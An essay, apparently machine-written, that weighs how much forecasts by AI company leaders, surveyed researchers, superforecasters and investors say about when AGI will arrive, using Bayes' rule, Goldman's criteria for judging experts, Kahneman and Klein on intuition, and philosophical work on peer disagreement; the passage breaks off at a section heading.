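# How much the beliefs of experts and investors tell us about when AGI will arrive

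## Who expects AGI soon and what their forecasts say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from next year to the end of the century and beyond. Few people can check the technical arguments for these dates, so many look at who believes them instead. Heads of AI companies, many AI researchers and some large funders expect AGI within a few years, and investors have put enormous sums into the companies trying to build it.

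Some people argue that AGI is probably near, or at least that the chance is too big to ignore, because well-informed people and investors with large sums at stake expect it soon. This argument appears in public debate, policy discussions and charities' decisions about where to give.

The claim that AGI is probably near is much stronger than the claim that the chance of it is too big to ignore. Accepting the first means trusting the experts to be right more often than not. The second requires far less, and careful defenders mostly stick to it. They point out that someone who puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at well under 1% is claiming near-certainty on a hard question about which able people disagree. Anyone's reading of the technical arguments may be mistaken, so even people who disagree with the credible experts overall should give their view some weight. Several of the world's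 largest and most inventive companies have made AGI their goal, and outsiders keep funding the attempt. AGI also breaks no known law of physics, unlike many other things that clever people have believed in. A fairly sceptical estimate might put a 25% chance on AGI in the next hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Cutting the coming decade's share to a fifth of that still leaves 0.5%, which is not small for an event of this size.

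Critics reply that smart people's belief is not enough, since plenty of intelligent people have studied UFOs and extrasensory perception for years and come away convinced. They think we should ask the experts for their reasons and judge those. Deferring to climate scientists makes sense because they draw on a mature science, with measurements and models that other scientists have challenged for decades. AGI forecasts have much less behind them and are hard to refute. If someone gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in the next decade and it doesn't arrive, nobody can show that 2% was wrong. Critics add that company heads have commercial reasons to name early dates, and that many investors do not understand the technology they are funding.

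Most people on either side would accept that the beliefs of experts and investors are some evidence about when AGI will arrive, but they disagree about how much. That depends first on what the experts and investors actually said. It is hard to argue from their agreement because "AGI soon" covers forecasts of different things, made at different times and under different conditions.

### What forecasters mean by AGI and by a timeline

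Forecasters use several terms for their target, and these terms mean different things. Transformative AI is AI that affects the economy or human survival at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition does not specify what the system can do. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AGI has no fixed definition, so a forecast of when it will arrive means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

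A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches some milestone. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. The median doesn't show how spread out the distribution is. Someone with a median of 2045 may still see a 15% chance of AGI by 2030, and someone with a median of 2030 may think there is a fair chance that it takes until 2060. A timeline is short if much of its probability falls within about the next ten years.

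Even people who have the same AI system in mind may be forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between when an AI with given capabilities will exist, when it will change the physical world, when humans will drop out of AI research, and when human decisions will no longer be able to alter the outcome. The first could come years before the second. Most of the forecasts below concern what an AI system could do, whether or not anybody lets it.

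### Company leaders, their staff and their investors

The earliest forecasts come from the leaders of AI companies. Leaders at firms like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). "Human-level" is a vague term, and only some of them have defined it. Anthropic was more specific than most when it told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems with the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that could work on their own for days or weeks.

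Not everyone who works on the dangers of advanced AI believed this. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. Redwood studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. The author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to make it more precise before it could be tested against events.

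Some employees of frontier AI companies share the executives' belief in rapid progress. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It says, "The world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research." One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, went further in a comment, writing that the labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. The statement itself is more guarded, since it uses the word "could", gives no date, and concerns only the automation of AI research, which is narrower than AGI, though many people expect it to lead quickly to AGI.

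Nathan Benaich of the venture firm Air Street Capital has made an unusually blunt forecast for an investor. His *State of AI Report* for 2026, published in October, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether this forecast can be graded, that the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich grades his predictions each year and has said that one with several conditions counts as correct only if all of them come true, but it is hard to see how he could apply that rule to this one. The prediction is some evidence of the mood among investors, but without a definition, readers can't tell whether Benaich and, say, a cautious academic disagree.

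### Researchers who publish at AI conferences

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest-running source on researchers' views. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading venues answered the survey (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continued without serious disruption.

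*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods in this field, reports that the corresponding median a year earlier was 2060. The median therefore moved 13 years closer in about one year. The questions were nearly identical in both rounds, so wording can't explain the shift. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys very likely contributed. Some of the shift could also come from a change in the pool of respondents, since the 2022 survey drew on only two conferences.

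The year 2047 was calculated from the survey answers, and no respondent had to name it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and merged the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement calls. The merged curve also hides how widely the researchers' forecasts differ, since the thousands of individual forecasts are not clustered around the late 2040s.

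The newest round of the AI Impacts survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". The researchers replied in 2024, before most of the coding agents that changed people's minds in 2026 existed. A survey from autumn 2026 is more recent but covered a different topic. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in it favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could hold that view with a median AGI forecast of 2030 or 2070, so the result is little evidence of when they expect AGI.

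### The LEAP panel and the superforecasters

More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

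The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. The panelists then forecast when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

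The supposition matters, and it tends to drop out in retelling. Even the institute's own heading for the result speaks of a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". But 2050 is the halfway point only within the 80% of cases where AGI comes before 2100. To get the plain chance of AGI by 2050 one has to multiply:

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

So the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The same arithmetic gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Seven years is a modest correction, but people compare the 2050 figure with unconditional medians from other groups.

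These products are approximate because each multiplies the median answers to two separate questions, and the same person need not give the median answer to both. Suppose a panel had three experts. Anna gives AGI before 2100 a 95% chance and, if it comes by then, an 80% chance of coming by 2050. Ben's two answers are 80% and 20%, and Carla's are 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances for 2050 are 76%, 16% and 20%, so the true median is 20%. The error disappears if the people who think AGI is more likely also expect it earlier. If Ben's and Carla's second answers were swapped, the three chances would be 76%, 40% and 8%, and the median would be 40%. That pattern seems more likely in a real panel, so 40% is probably not far off. Calculating an exact figure would require each panelist's pair of answers.

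In this wave, superforecasters no longer fitted their reputation for caution about AI. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected that, at the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate would be ones that take a human expert between three and four hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

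### The AI Futures Project

Some of the shortest published timelines with explicit definitions come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027. News reports have misstated the group's dates, probably partly because of the scenario's title. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives the group's own record. One forecaster's median for AGI was 2031 when the scenario appeared, four years after the date in the title. It had moved to 2033 by July 2025 and to 2035 by November 2025, and was still 2035 in January 2026.

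The group's forecasts then moved earlier. The first of several milestones it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, mainly because the length of coding task that AI can handle had been doubling faster than the group had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods, such as extrapolating how much AI speeds up AGI companies' engineers, and arrived at slightly shorter timelines.

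In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening so soon. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that makes a company's human researchers dispensable, to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

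The forecasters say they wrote this update in a hurry. They checked the new dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but the METR report influenced them most. To their credit, they publish their medians and move them both earlier and later. Ten months before this post, however, one member of the group had a median of 2035 for AGI. Because a forecast can move that far in ten months, this one is a good record of how the evidence looked to a few attentive people in November 2026, but it probably should not persuade anyone that the uncertainty is now only a year or two wide.

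Others who read the same METR report did not reach the same conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured the speed of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They suspect that this step will need data from fields where data is slow to collect. Evidence that AI will excel at AI research sooner should therefore not change their view of the next step much.

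| Group | When they answered | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | by late 2025 | "human-level AI", loosely defined | 2026–2029 |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Conference researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | median 2047 |
| Conference researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | full automation of labour: machines can do every occupation | median 2116 |
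| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody deliberately slows down | 35–65% before 2028 |

### How much the wording decides

The two rows for conference researchers are 69 years apart, although they come from the same survey in the same month. AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows that the second group tended to give much later dates. These answers seem inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the full automation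 of labour should come no later than HLMI.

Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Some people also dispute that an occupation is nothing more than its tasks, because coordinating the tasks may itself be a skill, but few of them would defend a gap of seven decades on that ground. The questions asked beforehand may explain part of the gap. Participants in the second group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will give a later date than someone who has read an abstract phrase about tasks. If so, many respondents had no settled view of the year before they were asked, and the survey itself helped shape their answers.

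The same thing happens with probabilities. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on existential risk that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in different ways. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed some familiar rare events for comparison, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This is an extreme case, because tiny probabilities are notoriously hard to elicit, and dates for AGI should be less sensitive to wording. Still, it suggests that any single survey number may depend heavily on how the question was phrased.

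LEAP's AGI milestone looks much easier to reach than HLMI, because HLMI covers every task, while LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and requires only 90% of the remaining tasks. Yet LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 in 2026, after three more years of rapid progress, while the conference researchers had given HLMI a median of 2047 in 2023. The two panels contain different people, and LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that a majority of panelists agree it qualifies. Even so, respondents probably don't weigh each clause of a definition, and may be answering something closer to "when will the really big thing happen?" The institute's own report also describes the milestone inconsistently. The main text uses the definition with the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority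 of non-physical work tasks", which is a harder test.

Different definitions don't explain the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project, though. TED-AI has to beat the top experts at virtually everything, so the AI Futures Project is forecasting a more demanding milestone on capability and still expects it decades earlier. Some of the gap exists because LEAP's panelists answered half a year before the METR report. In January 2026, the AI Futures forecaster with the 2035 median still expected the milestone perhaps twenty years earlier than LEAP's experts had that spring, after allowing for their condition. The remaining gap reflects a real disagreement about the world.

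### The 2030 scenario question

One LEAP result shows how a survey answer can be reported as a claim that respondents never made. In the first wave, in 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

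The panelists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. In November 2025, an EA Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

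Two imaginary panelists illustrate the problem. The first is certain that AI in 2030 will be middling, but she expects 23% of the panel to vote "rapid" anyway because experts disagree about everything. The second thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be dramatic enough for every panelist to vote "rapid", and a 77% chance that none will. On average, he also expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid". They give the same number even though she thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of happening. In general, the expected vote share equals the probability only if the panel would be unanimous in whichever future came about, and nobody expects that of AI experts.

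The institute chose the odd wording because nobody can directly measure whether progress was "rapid". Organisers who want to reward accuracy need something they can count, such as the panel's later votes. One of the report's authors defended the design on these grounds and at first maintained that the results could be presented as probabilities, with a note that they referred to the best-matching scenario. After another blogger, titotal, took up the criticism, the institute changed the text. By December 2, 2025, the report stated that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its announcement in the same way. The old reading had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger wrote in a summary that month that the average expert gives "only a 23% chance".

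The same post also complained that the slow scenario was itself ambitious and that panelists had no way to vote for near-stagnation. The author answered that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. It was fair to worry that such a high floor could anchor panelists' answers. That worry now matters much less in practice because progress since then has been faster than most forecasts, as Todd (2026) found for superforecasters, the public and AI experts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

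The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this mistake because respondents directly estimate the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but it is the probability of a vote's outcome, and the vote could lag behind the technology if panelists disagree about whether a system qualifies.

### What the groups agree on

Forecasters broadly agree that AI will matter a great deal. In the eighth wave of LEAP, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, which includes electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which is reserved for events like the rise of humans. They therefore gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity. Superforecasters gave about 66%, and among people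 who had answered the same question nine months earlier, they had raised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts. Levels 9 and 10 come closest to what people mean by transformative AI, and experts gave them a combined 35%.

There is also fairly wide agreement that AGI has a real chance of arriving within decades. The LEAP experts are not a group of enthusiasts, and their forecasts imply about a one in five chance by 2039. This is the most useful figure in the section for the modest version of the argument from agreement, because it does not depend on anyone who sells AI or has staked a reputation on a 2027 forecast. Someone who gives AGI a fraction of a 1% chance over the next decade or so disagrees with the middle of this panel as well as its fringe.

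Experts disagree about whether AGI will arrive within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds them divided over the extent and timing of advances between now and 2030, even in specialised fields. Within LEAP, the most optimistic quarter of experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs will make up half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter forecast a tenth. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will outdo the best experts at nearly everything by the end of next year. LEAP's experts, answering that spring, gave a smaller chance of reaching an easier milestone within thirteen years.

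## How one person's opinion counts as evidence

Suppose an AI researcher says that AGI will arrive within ten years, and a listener can't check her reasons. How much her statement should change his view depends on how likely she was to make it if it is true, compared with if it is false. If she was about as likely to say it either way, he has learned little.

### Bayes' rule applied to testimony

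Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. For a person who says "soon", the rule is:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{says "soon"})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{says "soon"})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{says "soon"}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{says "soon"}\mid\text{false})}$$

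The left side is the listener's odds after hearing the statement. The first fraction on the right is his odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive soon, and the researcher would say "soon" with probability 0.8 if that were true and 0.4 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so hearing "soon" raises the listener's odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. Someone else might say "soon" with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. The ratio is then only about 1.06, and the listener's estimate rises from 10% to about 10.5%.

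The second person may well be cleverer than the first, but the formula has no term for intelligence. Intelligence matters only if it makes a person's statements on this question follow the truth more closely. A brilliant physicist who has barely looked at AI might have a ratio close to 1, while a less gifted engineer who seldom says "soon" without good reason could have a ratio of 5. The table shows what happens to a 10% estimate in each case, assuming every speaker says either "soon" or "not soon".

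| Speaker | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Estimate after "soon" | Estimate after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.80 | 0.40 | 18% | 3.6% |
| Habitual optimist | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Cautious engineer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 36% | 5.8% |

When the habitual optimist says "soon", the estimated probability that AGI will arrive soon barely changes, but hearing them say "not soon" would nearly halve it. This is why people pay attention when someone says something contrary to their usual view. If the head of an AI company said that AGI was at least twenty years away, that would probably be stronger evidence than another early date from them.

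The future can't affect what anyone says today, so the likelihood ratio has to come from present facts that bear on both what people say and when AGI will arrive. For example, if current methods need only more computing power to reach AGI, AGI is more likely to come soon, and people who work with those methods may be able to tell that this is all they need. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, compares a person's belief to litmus paper, which is evidence of acid only because its colour varies reliably with acidity. In his other example, it has rained on 80% of the days for which a weather forecaster predicted rain, so her next prediction of rain is good evidence that it will rain.

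Nobody can count hits for AGI predictions as they can for the forecaster's, so the 0.8 and 0.4 in the example are guesses, and two sensible listeners could guess quite differently. Still, the formula limits what they can consistently believe. To go from 10% to 50% on one person's word, a listener must think that person is nine times as likely to say "soon" if AGI is coming soon as if it isn't, which is a lot to believe of any AGI forecaster. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes a ratio of about 10.

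A listener who has also heard the expert's reasons has to avoid counting them twice. Kelly argued in 2005 that someone's belief adds nothing to the evidence behind it, though he later changed his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) gives a good counterexample. When a forensic expert concludes that the evidence points to the defendant's guilt, jurors who have seen the same evidence still learn something from the expert's conclusion, because they might have misread the evidence. Similarly, someone who has already raised his forecast because of METR's measurements should move it less on hearing that an expert found them persuasive, but he should probably still move it a little.

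### How an outsider can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He defines an expert in the strong sense as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. In a weaker sense, an expert need only know the evidence and what leading researchers think of it, and may still be wrong about the main question. Many people are experts on AGI timelines in the weaker sense, but it is hard to establish whether anyone is an expert in the strong sense before we know when AGI will arrive.

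Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, the experts' own interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, because only experts can check many of the premises. But they can watch how a debate goes, and if one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't answer the main ones, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, since debaters can practise them. Watching debates works relatively well for AGI, because much of the argument is public and some of the premises are easy to check. For example, anyone can find out whether an AI system can now do a task that a sceptic called impossible. But both sides have answers to most of the objections. When Tadepalli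 objects that fast AI research needn't lead quickly to AI that excels at everything, a novice can follow the point but has little idea how much weight to give it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle such issues themselves, because experts have more training.

Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they would have had some chance of noticing a mistake by the first expert. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence.

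Appraisals by other experts include degrees, prizes and jobs at respected institutions. These are easy to look up, but the people who award them are mostly judging something other than the ability to predict when AGI will arrive. Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize recognised discoveries behind modern machine learning, and conference reviewers judge whether a paper is sound. Superforecasters have a credential for forecasting, but they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so.

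As for interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Research funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and research funded by drug companies only 5% of the time. As a rough estimate, if half of the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion, the company-funded research would have missed at least 90% of the bad drugs. The absence of an unfavourable conclusion would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of the drug. For the nonprofit research the limit would be about 4.2. The figure of one half is made up, and companies may have tended to fund research on their better drugs. But the calculation shows how even a sincere and competent source can give us almost no evidence when its answer suits its interests.

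If everything else is equal, an outsider should prefer an expert with no conflict of interest to one who has one. That advice is less useful for AGI because neutral experts are scarce. Company leaders gain from predicting early dates, and a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, considers the case where all the experts may have biases or interests that conflict with the outsider's, and suspects that this is usually the case.

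Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2001, only people with special training could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches astronomers get such predictions right again and again can infer that they know something, even if he never understands how they do it.

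AGI forecasters can't build up a record of this kind, because AGI will arrive for the first time only once, and even that result would be limited evidence about who had forecast well. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and another gives it 6%. If it arrives by then, the result favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by 0.94 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. If the forecasts were instead 2% and 0.1% and AGI didn't arrive, the result would favour the lower one by only 1.02 to 1, so critics are right that a small probability is almost impossible to refute with a single case. Forecasters can build records on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but these test only part of what is needed to predict when AGI will arrive.

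Goldman's five criteria work well for judging doctors, mechanics and astronomers. For AGI forecasters, the best one is mostly missing and the other four are weaker than usual. That is a reason to keep the likelihood ratio for any single forecaster fairly close to 1, although it doesn't show that the ratio is exactly 1.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Many statements about AGI are expert intuitions, such as a researcher's feeling, after years of working with AI models, that AGI is close or that something important is missing. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes, such as those of firefighting commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree about when professionals' intuitions deserve trust but mostly agreed.

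"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting a person's intuitive judgment. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs reliably related to what happens next. The person must also have had enough chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. These nurses could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

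A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and strongly felt that he knew who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but the feeling stayed just as strong. He and Klein add that weak, repetitive evidence tends to make people overconfident because it all seems to fit together.

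AGI forecasting clearly fails the second condition, since nobody has been able to practice predicting AGI and then check the result. Whether it fails the first is less clear. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as an environment with roughly zero validity, citing a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. When AGI arrives depends partly on politics, because governments could slow development and wars could interrupt the supply of chips. But some technical trends, such as growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, have been fairly regular for years and may well be valid cues for the next year or two. No one has been able to learn from experience how these trends relate to AGI.

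A person can have excellent intuition about one task and very little about a closely related one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Their example is a financial analyst who can tell whether a firm will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an AI researcher who runs hundreds of experiments gets feedback within hours or weeks, and may become very good at guessing whether a change to a model will help. This gives her no practice at guessing the year AGI will arrive, but her confidence can easily carry over to that question. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that found real expertise in test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, among others. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements,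 or even than chance. Given that review, his claim is too sweeping for experts in general, but it is more plausible for questions like the date of AGI.

These findings are about intuition, but some AGI forecasts rest on explicit models. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 studies, equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Rules have the advantage in unpredictable environments because they pick up weak cues and apply them consistently. This is some reason to prefer a published trend extrapolation to an executive's feeling about the next few years. However, a good rule needs a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. There are no earlier AGIs, and conditions will change a great deal if AI speeds up AI research.

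This applies to sceptics' intuitions too. A professor who feels that AGI is fifty years away has had no more feedback than a founder who feels that it is three years away. If neither feeling is a reliable sign of when AGI will arrive, neither should change a listener's estimate much, and he will end up sceptical only if he was sceptical to begin with.

### When equally good judges disagree

Experts often contradict one another. Philosophers have studied a simplified version of disagreement, in which two people who disagree have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. They call such people epistemic peers.

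The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Christensen's standard example of a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One works out in his head that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less sure of $43 and consider $45 about equally likely. He should divide his confidence between the two answers rather than average them to get $44, which neither friend calculated.

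The strictest form of the conciliatory view, the equal weight view, gives a peer's conclusion exactly as much weight as one's own. Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that denying the equal weight view leads to an absurdity. Two peers might disagree on a hundred questions and never learn any of the answers. If one of them were entitled to stay 70% confident in his own answer each time, he could conclude that he had probably been right in about seventy cases and was the better judge. He would have reached that conclusion just by noticing that they disagreed, without checking a single answer.

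Kelly replies that the quality of the original reasoning has to count. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports giving a hypothesis a 20% chance. One gives it 20% and the other gives it 80%. On the equal weight view, they should both move to 50%, so the one who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who reasoned badly. In another of his cases, the evidence supports only 30%, but both people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, they should both settle on 80% after they meet. Kelly finds it hard to believe that meeting someone who had made a similar mistake could make such confidence reasonable.

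Kelly thinks the original evidence and the opinions of peers both count, and their relative weight varies from case to case. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should still lose some confidence if her colleagues examine it carefully and reject it, because she knows she could have made a mistake. The opinions matter more as more peers reach their conclusions independently, and eventually they can outweigh the original evidence almost entirely.

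Suppose two AI experts have read the same papers, but one gives AGI within five years a 50% chance and the other gives it 5%. On the equal weight view, each should move to roughly 27%. On Kelly's view, both should also become less sure of their original estimates, but whoever read the evidence better should move less. We can't tell from the two numbers alone which expert that is.

The views agree about outsiders who know nothing except the two opinions. Kelly accepts that if they hear one well-informed person say 20% and another say 80%, they can reasonably settle on 50%. The dispute matters more for people who have worked through some of the arguments themselves. On Kelly's view, they may lean towards the side they think reasoned better, but they should remember that they are probably worse at judging this than the experts are.

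Real experts are seldom exact peers. A superforecaster may be better at handling probabilities, while an AI researcher knows more about the technology, and it's hard to say who is better placed overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this uncertainty makes little difference, because two people with no good reason to think either is better placed should plausibly respond as peers would. Extreme cases are an exception. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that someone whose colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4 needn't become less sure, and should suspect that something is wrong with the colleague. But no one's case for or against AGI within ten years is nearly that strong.

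Disagreement puts particular pressure on very low estimates. Someone who gives AGI within ten years a 0.1% chance may meet a well-informed person who gives it 20%. Suppose he thinks there is only a 5% chance that she is the one whose number he should use. A weighted average then gives:

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.20 \approx 0.011$$

His estimate has risen from 0.1% to 1.1%, although he still thinks she is almost certainly the worse guide. The modest claim that the chance of AGI is too big to ignore rests on this arithmetic. The result depends on the method, because averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would leave him at about 0.13%. It also depends on giving her view as much as 5% of the weight, and critics say that being so generous would make us take all sorts of strange beliefs seriously.

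### The comparison with religious belief

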